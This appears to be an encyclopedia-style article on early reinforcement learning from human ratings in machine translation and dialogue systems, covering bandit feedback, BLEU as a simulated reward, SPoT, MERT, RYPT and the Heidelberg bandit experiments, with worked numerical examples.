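# Reinforcement learning from human feedback before chatbots: user ratings in translation, summarisation and other language tasks

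## Learning from ratings, and why researchers tried it on translation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system to produce outputs that score well on signals derived from human judgements. The term is best known from chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose developers collect people's rankings of alternative answers, train a model to predict those rankings, and use its scores to adjust the chatbot. Before these chatbots existed, researchers had been using ratings, comparisons and clicks since 2001 to improve systems that translate, summarise, caption images or plan sentences. Machine translation became their main testbed.

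### Training on references and training on ratings

A translation system usually learns by imitation, in a process called supervised training. Its developers collect source sentences with human translations, known as reference translations, and adjust the system until it gives each reference a high probability. For the German sentence "Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt", the reference might be "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital". Each training step makes those five English words a little more probable, without using the system's own attempts at the sentence.

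Training on ratings begins with those attempts. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.3 to "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital" and 0.7 to "Heavy thunderstorm about the main city". The second translation is poor because it uses dictionary senses of *über* and *Hauptstadt* that do not fit. A real system spreads its probability over far more candidates. This distribution over possible outputs is called the policy, and training changes it.

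The system now draws a candidate at random according to these probabilities. It happens to draw the poor one, and a reader gives it two stars out of five. On a scale from 0 to 1 that is 0.25, and this number is the reward. The aim of training is a policy with a high expected reward, which is the sum, over all outputs, of each output's probability times its reward:

expected reward = Σ p(output | source) × R(output)

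If the good candidate would have earned five stars, a reward of 1.0, the policy's expected reward is 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.25, or 0.475. A policy that gave the good candidate a probability of 0.8 and the poor one 0.2 would have an expected reward of 0.85. Most systems in this line of work raise expected reward by policy gradient, a method that samples an output and changes its probability in proportion to its reward.

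The reader supplied neither a correct translation nor a score for the other candidate. Researchers call such a signal bandit feedback. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) explains that the name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, who learns only what the machine he has just played pays out. The paper compares this with online advertising, where a website finds out whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it displayed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. A system that learns from bandit feedback has to explore by trying different outputs, because if it always displayed "Heavy thunderstorm about the main city", it would never discover that the alternative earns five stars.

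*The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Stefan Riezler of Heidelberg University, compares the situation to that of a translation student whose teacher sometimes provides a model translation but more often only indicates how well the student did. Riezler also describes a way to train a system when human ratings are scarce. Developers can use the ratings they have to train a separate model that predicts the reward for outputs nobody has judged, and this model can then score as many translations as the training needs. It is called a reward model, or a "reward estimator" in some early papers. Riezler's argument for it is that predicting a rating is arguably easier than producing a translation.

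### BLEU, and how it can replace a rater

Long before anyone trained translation systems on ratings, developers needed a quick way to compare one system with another. The usual tool is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, BLEU calculates the share of a translation's sequences that also occur in a reference translation, counting a repeated sequence no more often than it appears in the reference. The score is the fourth root of the product of these four shares. If the translation is shorter than the reference, the score is also multiplied by a penalty of exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the translation.

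With "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital" as the reference, and ignoring capital letters, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Candidate | One word | Two words | Three words | Four words | Length factor | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy thunderstorm over the capital | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Thunderstorm over the capital | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Severe thunderstorm over the capital | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 |
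| No thunderstorm over the capital | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Heavy thunderstorm about the main city | 3/6 | 1/5 | 0/4 | 0/3 | 1 | 0.00 |

The last row scores zero only because it covers a single sentence. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole collections of text, where some four-word sequence nearly always matches, so people who apply it to single sentences smooth it. Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2017) replaced any count of zero with 0.01 in *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation*, which reports on a competition that Amazon and Heidelberg University organised. The same change would raise the last row's score to about 0.03.

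The middle rows show a more serious weakness. "Severe thunderstorm over the capital" is a good translation and "No thunderstorm over the capital" means the opposite, yet they get the same score. *Can machine translation systems be evaluated by the crowd alone* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2015) lists both faults among the known limits of automatic scores, which favour wording that happens to resemble the reference and miss errors of meaning such as a missing negation.

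Even so, BLEU can stand in for a rater because it turns any output into a number between 0 and 1, which is all a learner needs. An experimenter can hide the reference translation, compute BLEU for whatever the system proposes, and give the system only the score. The system then gets as little information as it would from a user's star rating. The experiment takes almost no resources and can be repeated at will. Because the references exist, the experimenter can also train a second system on them and see how much of its improvement the first system achieves from scores alone. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy call this design standard in bandit research, but caution that training on partial feedback cannot be expected to beat training on full references.

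Simulated feedback of this kind leaves out most of what makes human ratings hard to learn from. Human ratings are coarse, vary between raters, and may be consistently harsh or generous. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) pointed out that all the earlier work they knew of trained on exactly the score it aimed to improve, an assumption they called highly unrealistic. A rise in BLEU after training on BLEU is good evidence that an algorithm can learn from single numbers, but weak evidence that it can learn from human ratings.

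### Statistical and neural translation

The field moved from one kind of translation system to another during this research, and what a rating can change depends on the kind of system. A statistical system assembles many candidate translations from fragments found in parallel texts and ranks them by a weighted sum of features. One feature might reflect how often human translators rendered *Hauptstadt* as "capital", and another how common the English word sequence is. Exponentiating each candidate's weighted sum and dividing by the total of the exponentiated values gives the candidate's probability. The number of weights can be small, as in the Amazon and Heidelberg competition, where a statistical baseline used 14 features. The system learns from ratings by adjusting these weights. In the simplest arrangement, it only reorders a list of candidates it already has.

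A neural system uses a network instead of such a list. The network reads the source sentence and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming first in the translation. It then does the same for each later position, given the words it has already produced. The probability of "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital" is the probability of "Heavy", times that of "thunderstorm" after "Heavy", and so on to the end. Thousands to millions of weights determine these probabilities.

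Kreutzer (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, a doctoral thesis from Heidelberg, explains what this means for learning. A statistical system of this type proposes a whole translation as a single choice, which closely matches the gambler's problem. A neural system makes a series of choices and gets feedback only at the end. If a reader gives two stars to "Heavy thunderstorm about the main city", the rating doesn't show which words were right and which were wrong. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as sentences get longer.

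Industry switched to neural translation at about the same time as researchers. In August 2017 Facebook announced in *Transitioning entirely to neural machine translation* that all its translation systems now used neural networks. These systems covered more than 2,000 language directions and 4.5 billion translations a day. The older systems could consider only several words at a time and struggled with pairs such as English and Turkish, which have very different word orders. The change raised BLEU by a relative 11 percent on average across all languages.

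### The argument for translation as a testbed

Nguyen and colleagues open their paper by calling machine translation "a natural candidate problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback". Their main reason is that someone who knows both languages can rate a proposed translation much faster than they could write one. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, note that writing a reference translation or correcting a machine's output also takes professional expertise. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy mention a setting where people could only give ratings, the simultaneous translation of speech, because a listener has time only for a quick verdict.

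None of these papers tested the claim by timing the work, but there is some evidence on price. Graham and colleagues hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to score translations on a 100-point scale. Statistically significant results cost around US$40 per translation system, for one language direction and one quality, either fluency or faithfulness of meaning. That was the cost of evaluating a finished system. Training one could take many more ratings, so the figure supports the claim that a single judgement is cheap but doesn't show what a whole training run would cost.

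Some services were already collecting ratings. Nguyen and colleagues reproduce the box that Facebook placed under translated posts. Their example, which is the source of the thunderstorm sentence, shows the German original, the English translation, a link reading "Rate this translation", and a scale of one to five stars. Kreutzer shows a similar five-star box from eBay. With billions of translations a day, ratings from even a tiny share of users would outnumber the judgements any research budget could buy. Facebook's engineers also had a sign that users notice things BLEU misses. When they added a bilingual word list that let the system turn "tmrw" into the Spanish "mañana", the BLEU score hardly changed, but people on Facebook rated the translations higher.

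Companies that collected star ratings did not necessarily train their systems on them. In *Machine Translation Output Reranking*, a patent application that Facebook filed in December 2014, Huang describes showing different translations of the same post to different groups of users and keeping the one with the best combined score. This procedure picks a translation for one post, whereas a system trained on the same ratings would have to improve on posts nobody had rated. In 2020 Kreutzer still found it unclear whether and how such companies used their ratings to improve their systems, and noted that such feedback was often used for evaluation or market analysis. According to Slator's *Facebook Patents Alternative to ‘Expensive’ BLEU*, the inventors behind another Facebook patent found that asking users to "rate" a translation often brought inconsistent answers, because users did not know on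 what basis to judge. They preferred to ask whether a translation was usable or understandable.

Ratings also let more people help. A user with no training in translation may still be able to tell, in Kreutzer's examples, whether the output makes sense, whether a word fits its context, and whether the translation served its purpose. Graham and colleagues used crowd workers who needed to know only the target language. To catch careless work, they mixed in deliberately degraded copies of translations and checked whether each worker scored them consistently. When they repeated an official 2012 evaluation of translation between Spanish and English, in both directions, the workers' ranking of the systems agreed with the original.

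Nguyen and colleagues hoped that cheaper feedback could "unlock previously ignored languages", those with few reference translations. This is reasonable for languages that have a modest number of references, which ratings could supplement. But their method, like nearly all the others, starts from a system that supervised training has already made fairly good, and a language with almost no translated text would still lack such a system.

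### What made the experiments practical

A laboratory without a large website's users could still do this research, because plenty of translated text was publicly available. Parliamentary proceedings, news commentary and transcripts of TED talks exist in several languages, already aligned sentence by sentence. An experimenter can train a first system on one part of this material and use the reference translations from another part only to compute simulated ratings.

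Translation researchers were also used to asking people to judge translations. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), later renamed the Conference on Machine Translation, has run human evaluations of competing systems since 2006. Graham and colleagues describe how the procedure changed from five-point scales for fluency and faithfulness to rankings of several translations from best to worst. The judges were mostly researchers who had entered systems, and they often disagreed. Still, the evaluations produced methods for collecting ratings and a record of how those ratings vary. Nguyen and colleagues used that record to add realistic variation to their simulated ratings.

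Translation also offered a ready-made task called domain adaptation, in which developers adjust a system trained on one kind of text for use on another. The two kinds can differ widely. Participants in the Amazon and Heidelberg competition started from public texts, including parliamentary debates and news, with sentences averaging 23 words. They had to adapt to product descriptions averaging fewer than seven, such as "brenndauer: mindestens 40 stunden" ("40 hour minimum burn time" in the reference translation). Domain adaptation suits an experiment on ratings because the starting system is good enough to produce output worth rating, but poor enough on the new material that an improvement will show. It also resembles a plausible use, adapting a general system to a single user or website for which no one will commission reference translations.

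### What makes translation hard

Most sentences have many correct translations. Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, tried to count them. They built a tool for writing equivalents of short phrases and combining them into longer ones, and annotators used it on 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences from a test set averaging 24 words per sentence. Pooling all the annotators' work gave a median of about 21 billion English translations per Arabic sentence and 26 billion per Chinese one, and a finer method of combining the work gave several times more. Even these collections were incomplete. An independent professional translation still differed from its closest match in the collection by an average of 19 percent for Arabic and 34 percent for Chinese, measured in word edits relative to length.

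BLEU with a single reference marks down nearly all of those billions of acceptable translations. Human raters have an advantage in principle, because they can accept a good translation however it is worded. But they can also disagree about which of many acceptable versions is best, and a rating of one version gives the learner no direct information about the others.

A more awkward problem is that the people most likely to use a translation cannot read the original. Someone who knows no German can see that "Heavy thunderstorm about the main city" is bad English, but cannot tell that "No thunderstorm over the capital" is wrong, and might give it five stars. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the crowd workers who produced the WMT ratings they used judged faithfulness by comparing the machine's output with a reference translation. A website cannot do this if it is collecting ratings because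 it lacks references. It must either pay bilingual raters, who cost more, or accept ratings that mostly measure how natural the output sounds.

The number of possible outputs is another difficulty. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a twenty-word sentence allows 50,000 to the power of 20 sequences, or about 10 to the 94th. Nguyen and colleagues use this figure to show the difficulty facing a learner, which gets to test exactly one of them. Kreutzer notes that earlier studies of reinforcement learning from human feedback, mostly in games, gave the learner between three and five actions. Even hundreds of billions of correct translations are a tiny share of 10 to the 94th, and a system that began by guessing would never find one.

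This is why researchers begin with a system that already translates passably, which concentrates the probability on a small set of sensible candidates. However, outputs to which the starting system assigns very low probability almost never appear, so raters have no chance to reward them. Commercial services narrow the choice further. Riezler points out that exploring means showing users translations the system scores as inferior, which companies will not do, so a user normally sees only the top-ranked translation.

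## Human judgements in language systems before neural networks

Before neural networks, many language systems built a list of candidate outputs, scored each one and returned the best. Researchers could therefore show people several candidates for the same input and fit the scores to their judgements. Three projects between 2001 and 2012 took a similar approach. A program called SPoT learned from people's ratings how a travel system should phrase its replies, and a translation metric called RYPT stored people's yes-or-no judgements of phrases for reuse. The third project trained a translation system on good-or-bad labels that researchers computed from reference translations rather than collected from people. None used reinforcement learning, though each contained parts of what later became RLHF.

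### SPoT and the phrasing of a travel system

*SPoT* (Walker, Rambow and Rogati, 2001) presented a program that used human ratings to learn sentence planning, which includes deciding how to divide information among sentences. AT&T was then developing AMELIA, a telephone system for planning trips, which faced this decision. If a caller asked to fly from Newark to Dallas on September 1, the system had to confirm both cities, the month and the day, because speech recognition makes mistakes, and ask for a departure time. It could put these five items into one question or spread them over several sentences.

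SPoT's generator started with a simple clause for each item and combined the clauses at random. One operation merged clauses with related verbs, so that "You are leaving from Newark" and "You are going to Dallas" became "You are traveling from Newark to Dallas". Others joined two clauses with "and", turned one into a relative clause, or put a full stop between them. The developers set the probability of each operation by hand and let the generator produce up to 20 different plans per turn. Many plans were clumsy, but the developers accepted this because a second component, the ranker, would pick the best one. This spared them from writing rules that always led to a good plan.

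To train a ranker of sentence plans, Walker, Rambow and Rogati (2002), in *Training a sentence planner for spoken dialogue using boosting*, generated 1,868 plans for 100 turns from 25 recorded dialogues. Walker and Rambow rated every plan themselves, from 1 to 5, for whether it was clear, well formed and suited to the conversation. For one caller travelling from Newark to Dallas, a plan that put all the details in a single question averaged 5. Another plan, which began "Leaving in September. Leaving on the 1st." and continued "What time would you, traveling from Newark to Dallas, like to leave?", averaged 2. At least one plan scored 4 or more in 97 of the 100 turns, so the ranker nearly always had a good plan to choose from.

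The ranker used RankBoost, an algorithm that Freund and colleagues published in 1998. RankBoost learns an order instead of predicting the ratings themselves. It first turns the ratings into pairwise comparisons between plans for the same turn. Twenty plans give up to 190 pairs, or fewer if some ratings tie. Each plan *x* has a set of yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains two or more pronouns, and its score is the sum of the weights of the features it has:

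F(x) = Σ αₛ hₛ(x)

Here hₛ(x) is 1 if the plan has feature *s* and 0 if it does not, and αₛ is the weight of that feature. Training lowers the following loss, summed over all pairs in which the judges preferred *x* to *y*:

loss = Σ exp(−(F(x) − F(y)))

A pair of plans with equal scores adds 1 to the loss. If the preferred plan leads by one point, the pair adds only 0.37, and if it trails by one point, the pair adds 2.72. All weights start at zero, and at each step RankBoost changes the one weight that lowers the loss most. SPoT's features came from 3,291 countable properties of the plans. Beginning with a confirmation added 0.94 to a plan's score. Two or more pronouns lowered the score by 0.85, and a third lowered it by another 0.34. The clumsy Newark plan has four pronouns, counting implied ones, so its score fell by 1.19.

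Walker and colleagues tested the ranker on turns it had not seen in training. The judges' favourite plans for each turn had an average rating of 4.82, compared with 4.56 for SPoT's choices and 2.76 for random choices. SPoT therefore closed 87 percent of the gap between random choices and the judges' favourites. A version whose features included no travel vocabulary averaged 4.55, which suggests that the ranker had learned something about sentences in general.

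These figures show only that SPoT had learned the taste of two people. To find out whether others shared it, Rambow, Rogati and Walker (2001), in *Evaluating a Trainable Sentence Planner for a Spoken Dialogue System*, asked 60 colleagues to read five dialogues and rate alternative replies at 20 points. Walker and colleagues give these averages:

| Source of the reply | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AMELIA's hand-written templates | 3.94 |
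| SPoT | 3.88 |
| The two judges' favourite plans | 3.76 |
| Two planners with hand-written rules | 3.50 and 3.38 |
| A separate sentence for every item | 3.01 |
| Random combination | 2.66 |

SPoT's average rating was significantly higher than those of the rule-based planners and did not differ significantly from those of the templates or the judges' favourites. AT&T's developers had refined the templates over about 18 months, while the ratings used to train SPoT took three person-days. The 60 colleagues were reading other people's conversations, so the result does not show whether SPoT would have helped callers book trips.

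Walker, Stent and colleagues, in *Individual and Domain Adaptation in Sentence Planning for Dialogue*, later examined how averaging ratings can hide disagreement between users. They had two users rate 600 restaurant recommendations from SPoT's successor, SPaRKy. One version of a recommendation got 1 from user A and 4 from user B, and another got 3 from A and 2 from B. Both versions average 2.5, although the users ranked them in opposite orders. Rankers trained on one person's ratings generally did better than rankers trained on a group's.

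SPoT's ranker served as a reward model, since it could score plans that nobody had judged. But it only picked from the generator's list, and the generator still combined clauses using the same hand-set probabilities. An earlier telephone system, ELVIS, had gone further. Walker (2000) described it in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*. ELVIS read email aloud and at first chose at random among several ways of running the conversation. After each of three tasks, 73 users filled in a satisfaction survey. From the 219 dialogues, Walker fitted a formula that explained 39 percent of the variation in satisfaction, mainly from how well the system had recognised speech and whether users thought they had completed the task.

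The formula's output then served as the reward in Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each choice in each situation. In a test with six new users, the learned policy did significantly better than the random one. ELVIS combined human ratings, a learned reward and reinforcement learning, but its policy only chose among prepared strategies. The formula also could not score new dialogues without human help, because it required each user's report of success and a hand-checked measure of speech recognition.

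### Minimum error rate training

A statistical translation system also chooses from a scored list, and its developers have to set the weights of the features in that score. In 2003 Franz Och introduced minimum error rate training (MERT), which became the usual method. It looks for the weights that give the system's chosen translations the highest score on a metric, normally BLEU, over a set of sentences with reference translations.

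Hopkins and May (2011), in *Tuning as Ranking*, give a small example that can show how the search works. A system has three candidates for the French "il ne va pas" and two features. Suppose the second feature has a fixed weight of 1 and MERT is adjusting the first weight, *w*:

| Candidate | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | System's score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he goes not | 2 | 4 | 2w + 4 | 0.28 |
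| he does not go | 3 | 8 | 3w + 8 | 0.42 |
| she not go | 6 | 1 | 6w + 1 | 0.12 |

Each score is a straight line in *w*. "He goes not" has the highest score when *w* is below −4, "he does not go" when it is between −4 and about 2.3, and "she not go" above that. The top-scoring translation changes only where the lines cross, so MERT doesn't have to try every value of *w*. It compares the quality of these three translations and puts *w* in the middle range. For a set of sentences, it collects all their crossing points and computes BLEU once for each interval between them. It then moves on to another weight. When no further change helps, the system translates the sentences again with the new weights, adds the new candidates to its lists and repeats the search.

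Minimum error rate training (MERT) requires a quality score for thousands of candidate translations, which is easy to get with BLEU but very expensive with people. *Feasibility of Human-in-the-loop Minimum Error Rate Training* (Zaidan and Callison-Burch, 2009) estimated that even at 10 seconds and 10 cents per candidate, having a person correct 100 candidates for each of 1,000 sentences would take 35 eight-hour days and cost $10,000. Further rounds of MERT would add to the cost.

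### RYPT and its store of judgements

Zaidan and Callison-Burch proposed asking people to judge phrases and reusing their answers across the candidate translations of a sentence, which overlap heavily. If a judge accepts "the patient" as a translation of "der Patient" in "the patient was isolated", the answer can be reused for "the patient was in isolation" and every other candidate for that sentence that contains the phrase.

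The RYPT metric scores a candidate translation by the ratio of "yes" nodes in a parse tree, which divides the source sentence into phrases nested inside longer phrases. For each phrase, a program finds the corresponding words in the translation and looks up whether a judge found them acceptable. In the paper's example, the answer is yes for 13 of 18 phrases, which gives a score of 0.72. Two rules fill in missing answers. If a phrase is wrong, the longer phrases that contain it are probably wrong too, and if a phrase is right, the shorter phrases inside it are probably right.

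For a trial on 250 German news sentences, Zaidan and Callison-Burch posted 3,873 tasks on Mechanical Turk. Each task showed a German phrase of up to four words with as many as ten English versions. In about four days, 115 workers supplied roughly 13,000 labels for $81.44, or 0.62 cents per label. The workers earned only about $1.95 an hour, which helps explain the low price. Their labels covered 39.4 percent of the phrases, and the two rules raised coverage to 72.9 percent. In a check on 50 sentences, with 27,900 further judgements, the rules' labels matched the majority opinion about 84 percent of the time.

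Zaidan and Callison-Burch then selected one translation of each sentence with RYPT and one with BLEU, and asked three workers which was more adequate. The workers preferred RYPT's choice in 46.1 percent of judgements and BLEU's in 36.0 percent, and called the two equal in the rest. They could see the reference translation, which probably helped BLEU, since BLEU selects the candidate that most resembles it. When workers living in Germany judged from the German sentence alone, they preferred RYPT's choice in 45.2 percent of judgements and BLEU's in 29.2 percent.

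RYPT had a large advantage in this comparison because people had already judged phrases from the candidates it was ranking. The result shows that stored judgements can help identify good translations among such candidates, but not that they would remain useful once training had changed the weights and the system began producing new phrases. Zaidan and Callison-Burch left a full MERT run with RYPT to future work, so the judgements were not used to train a translation system in this study.

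Hopkins and May later replaced MERT's search with pairwise ranking, much as SPoT's developers had ranked sentence plans. Their method adjusts the weights until the better candidate in each pair scores higher. It can handle thousands of features, whereas MERT becomes unreliable beyond a couple of dozen. Hopkins and May used an approximation to BLEU to decide which candidate was better. A person could in principle make that decision, but each round could require tens of thousands of comparisons, because the method kept up to 50 pairs per sentence and the training sets had between about 900 and 2,000 sentences.

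### Training on good-or-bad labels

In *Machine Translation with Binary Feedback*, Saluja, Lane and Zhang (2012) developed a way for a translation system to learn from users' good-or-bad ratings and a small set of reference translations.

Saluja and colleagues used a large-margin method, which tries to keep a safe distance between the scores of good and bad outputs. For a sentence with a reference translation, the method picks from the system's list the candidate with the highest BLEU and what they call the "most dangerous competitor", which the system scores highly despite its low BLEU. Training moves the weights towards the features of the first candidate and away from those of the competitor. The lower the competitor's BLEU, the larger the required gap between their scores.

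A sentence with only a label offers one translation and nothing to compare it with. Its loss is

max(0, 1 − ℓ × score)

where ℓ is 1 for a good translation and −1 for a bad one, and the score is the system's weighted sum divided by the length of the source sentence. A good translation with a score of 0.4 has a loss of 0.6, and training moves the weights towards its features. A bad translation with the same score has a loss of 1.4, and training moves them away. The loss disappears when a good translation scores at least 1 or a bad one at most −1.

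The labels came from a program rather than from users. Saluja and colleagues had about 182,000 Chinese travel sentences with English references, and set aside a fifth of them to generate feedback. The system translated these sentences, and the program computed the BLEU score of each translation against its reference. Scores above 80 out of 100 counted as good, scores below 20 counted as bad, and the experiment ignored the rest. The system trained on these labels and on 507 sentences with references, then translated the set-aside sentences again to obtain new labels, for ten rounds in all.

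On a test set of 246 sentences, BLEU rose from 37.97 to 43.15 after the final round, a gain of 5.18 points. The reported gain of more than 5.5 points refers to the ninth round, when the score peaked at 43.64. A comparison system tuned with MERT on the same 507 sentences reached 38.94. The labels marking translations as bad seem to have helped, since the test score rose by at most 1.75 points when the researchers dropped them and treated the good translations as extra references. But this variant also changed how the system used the good translations, so it does not isolate the effect of the bad ones.

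As in other simulations, the labels came from the same metric that measured success. They were also cleaner than real labels would be, since users would have to judge mediocre translations too. In *Online discriminative learning for machine translation with binary-valued feedback*, Saluja and Zhang (2014) later ran experiments with feedback from human evaluators and described the results as reasonably consistent with those of the larger simulations.

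Compared with the training of a chatbot, each of these projects lacked something:

| Project | Source of the judgements | Model that predicts judgements of new outputs | Effect on the system that produces outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPoT | Two of its developers | Yes, a ranker trained on pairs | None; the ranker picks from a list |
| ELVIS | 73 users | Partly; the formula needs human input | Learns which prepared strategy to use |
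| RYPT | 115 paid workers | No, a store of answers with rules for filling gaps | None |
| Binary feedback (2012) | BLEU | No | Changes the translation system's weights |

None of them used a model of human preferences to train a system that composed its own sentences.

### Learning from corrections

Professional translators often correct machine output, a task known as post-editing. Their corrections contain more information than a label because they provide a better translation. But Sokolov, Riezler and Cohen (2015) point out in *A Coactive Learning View of Online Structured Prediction in Statistical Machine Translation* that most earlier research on learning from post-edits had simulated them, using either independent reference translations or corrections of a similar system's output.

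Sokolov, Riezler and Cohen studied whether a translation system could learn from slight improvements to its output. In their algorithm, the system translates a sentence, a user returns a somewhat better version, and the system adjusts its weights by the difference between the two versions' features. They proved that if each improvement closes at least a fixed fraction α of the gap between the system's translation and the best one available, the system's average shortfall from the best translations shrinks towards zero. The shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. A smaller α slows learning but doesn't prevent it. In a French–English simulation that picked the improvements from lists of 1,000 candidates, learning was slower with α at 0.1 than with α at 1, but by much less than a factor of ten.

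The translation system could produce only 29 percent of the real post-edits, because the rest could not be built from its stock of fragments. This problem had not arisen in the simulation. The researchers had to replace each post-edit with a candidate that the system could produce. When they chose the candidate closest to the post-edit, the system's shortfall did not settle at a low level. Learning succeeded only when the replacement was both close to the post-edit and already scored well by the system. Ratings avoid this problem because users always rate translations that the system has produced.

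## Translation systems that learn from one score per sentence

From 2015 onward, researchers at Heidelberg University developed bandit structured prediction, a way to train a translation system on a single score for each sentence. "Bandit" refers to this single-score feedback, and "structured" means that the output is a whole sentence rather than one item from a short list. The group's first experiments used only simulated feedback, which a program computed from hidden reference translations.

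### The 2015 algorithm

In the version that Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy published in 2015, each round of training has four steps:

1. The system receives a source sentence.
2. It draws one translation at random, according to the probabilities it currently gives its candidates.
3. It receives one score for that translation.
4. It adjusts its weights and moves on to the next sentence.

The system was a statistical one that ranks candidates by weighted features, known as a log-linear model. The score was a loss, equal to 1 minus the reward, so a perfect translation had a loss of 0. The update is

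new w = w − γ × loss(y) × (φ(y) − average φ)

Here w is the weights, γ is the step size and φ(y) is the feature values of the translation *y* that the system drew. "Average φ" is the mean of the feature values over all candidates, weighted by their probabilities. The bracket is therefore the difference between the drawn translation's features and the average, and the update moves the weights away from that difference. The weights move further when the loss is higher and stay the same when the translation is perfect.

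The system learns nothing from a perfect translation and moves away from a nearly perfect one, but the rule is still right on average. In the thunderstorm example, the good translation has a probability of 0.3 and a loss of 0, and the poor one has a probability of 0.7 and a loss of 0.75. Suppose the system has a single feature, equal to 1 for the good translation and 0 for the poor one, so that its average is 0.3. The weight stays the same when the system draws the good translation, and rises by 0.75 × 0.3, or 0.225, times the step size when it draws the poor one. The poor one is drawn 70 percent of the time, so the average rise is 0.1575 times the step size. Someone who knew both scores could calculate directly how fast the expected reward grows with the weight, and that rate is also 0.1575.

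The same holds for any number of candidates and features. The true slope of the expected loss is a sum over all candidates, each counted in proportion to its probability. The system cannot calculate this sum because it would need a score for every candidate. But it draws candidates with these probabilities, so over many rounds each one influences the weights in the right proportion.

Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy used a theorem that Polyak and Tsypkin published in 1973 to prove that training converges if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, for example as 1/t in round *t*. It converges to a point where the slope of expected BLEU is zero, which may not be the best setting of the weights because expected BLEU can have many peaks.

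### From parliamentary debates to news

In the 2015 experiment, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy trained a French–English system on 1.6 million sentence pairs from the proceedings of the European Parliament, then used scores to adapt it to news commentary. The system had a list of 5,000 candidate translations for each sentence, and training adjusted the 15 weights that determined their order. The loss was 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score. Training went through 43,194 news sentences 100 times, for a total of about 4.3 million scores.

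The researchers compared this with dueling bandits, a method Yue and Joachims introduced in 2009. The method changes the weights slightly in a random direction and translates the sentence with both the old and the new weights. If the new weights give the better translation, it shifts the weights in that direction. This requires feedback on two translations per sentence instead of one, which the researchers thought was sometimes impossible to get from users.

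| Training on news commentary | BLEU (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2579 |
| One score per sentence | 0.2705 |
| Comparisons of two outputs | 0.2731 |
| Full supervision | 0.2854 |

Learning from single scores produced 46 percent of the improvement from full supervision, and learning from comparisons produced 55 percent. The fully supervised system used only 1,057 news sentences with reference translations to set its weights, so millions of scores improved translation less than about a thousand references did. The researchers had not expected the method to beat full supervision. They intended it for situations where nobody can provide references.

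### Comparing three learning objectives

Millions of rounds are far too many for a user who wants to adapt a translation system to their own needs. Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues acknowledged this in *Learning Structured Predictors from Bandit Feedback for Interactive NLP* (2016) and compared the original method, which minimises expected loss, with two alternatives.

The first alternative learns from pairwise comparisons. The system draws one translation in the usual way and another using the probabilities it would have if all its weights changed sign, which favours candidates it normally ranks low. The weights change only if the second translation is judged better, which means the system ranked the two wrongly. The update then shifts the weights in favour of the better translation.

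The second alternative, cross-entropy minimisation, divides the reward by the probability of the translation drawn, so a good translation to which the system gave a low probability causes a large change. This objective is convex, so training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. In theory, it should also need fewer rounds. For a permitted error ε, the bound on the number of rounds grows with 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for the other two objectives, although the two bounds use different measures of error.

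Sokolov and colleagues again adapted French–English systems from parliamentary debates to news commentary. One system reordered a fixed list using 15 features. The other started with around 200,000 active features and searched for translations again after each update. The table gives each system's BLEU score and the number of rounds until its performance on a separate set of sentences peaked.

| Objective | BLEU, 15 features | Rounds | BLEU, many features | Rounds |
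|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.2588 | – | 0.2651 | – |
| Expected loss | 0.2689 | 3.8 million | 0.2667 | 370,000 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.2745 | 1.2 million | 0.2733 | 115,000 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.2763 | 1.2 million | 0.2713 | 281,000 |
| Full supervision | 0.2841 | – | 0.2831 | – |

Pairwise learning was about three times as fast as the original method and produced better translations. The larger system needed fewer rounds only because the researchers split its training into 38 parallel parts and combined the most useful features after each pass.

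Cross-entropy minimisation did not show the speed advantage that theory predicted. Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) looked for the reason in a companion paper, *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, by measuring how much the updates varied over 767,000 rounds with equal step sizes. The expected-loss updates had about eight times the variance of the pairwise ones. The cross-entropy updates had about 100,000 times the variance of the expected-loss updates, because dividing by a small and unreliable probability can make a single update very large. The researchers set a minimum for this probability, but the updates still varied widely.

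Sokolov and colleagues also tested the objectives on simpler tasks, where the system could start with all its weights at zero. Pairwise learning needed the fewest rounds on each task, but it sometimes made more errors than expected loss. When sorting news articles into four categories, it got 8.3 percent wrong, compared with 3.1 percent for expected loss. In handwriting recognition, it got 33 percent of the letters wrong, compared with 26 percent.

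The researchers also preferred comparisons because people arguably find them easier than giving a number, an idea they traced to a 1927 paper by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Their experiments could not test this because the program made the comparisons, calculating the BLEU scores of both translations and reporting which was higher. The comparisons were therefore as consistent as the scores.

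### BLEU as a reward for neural systems

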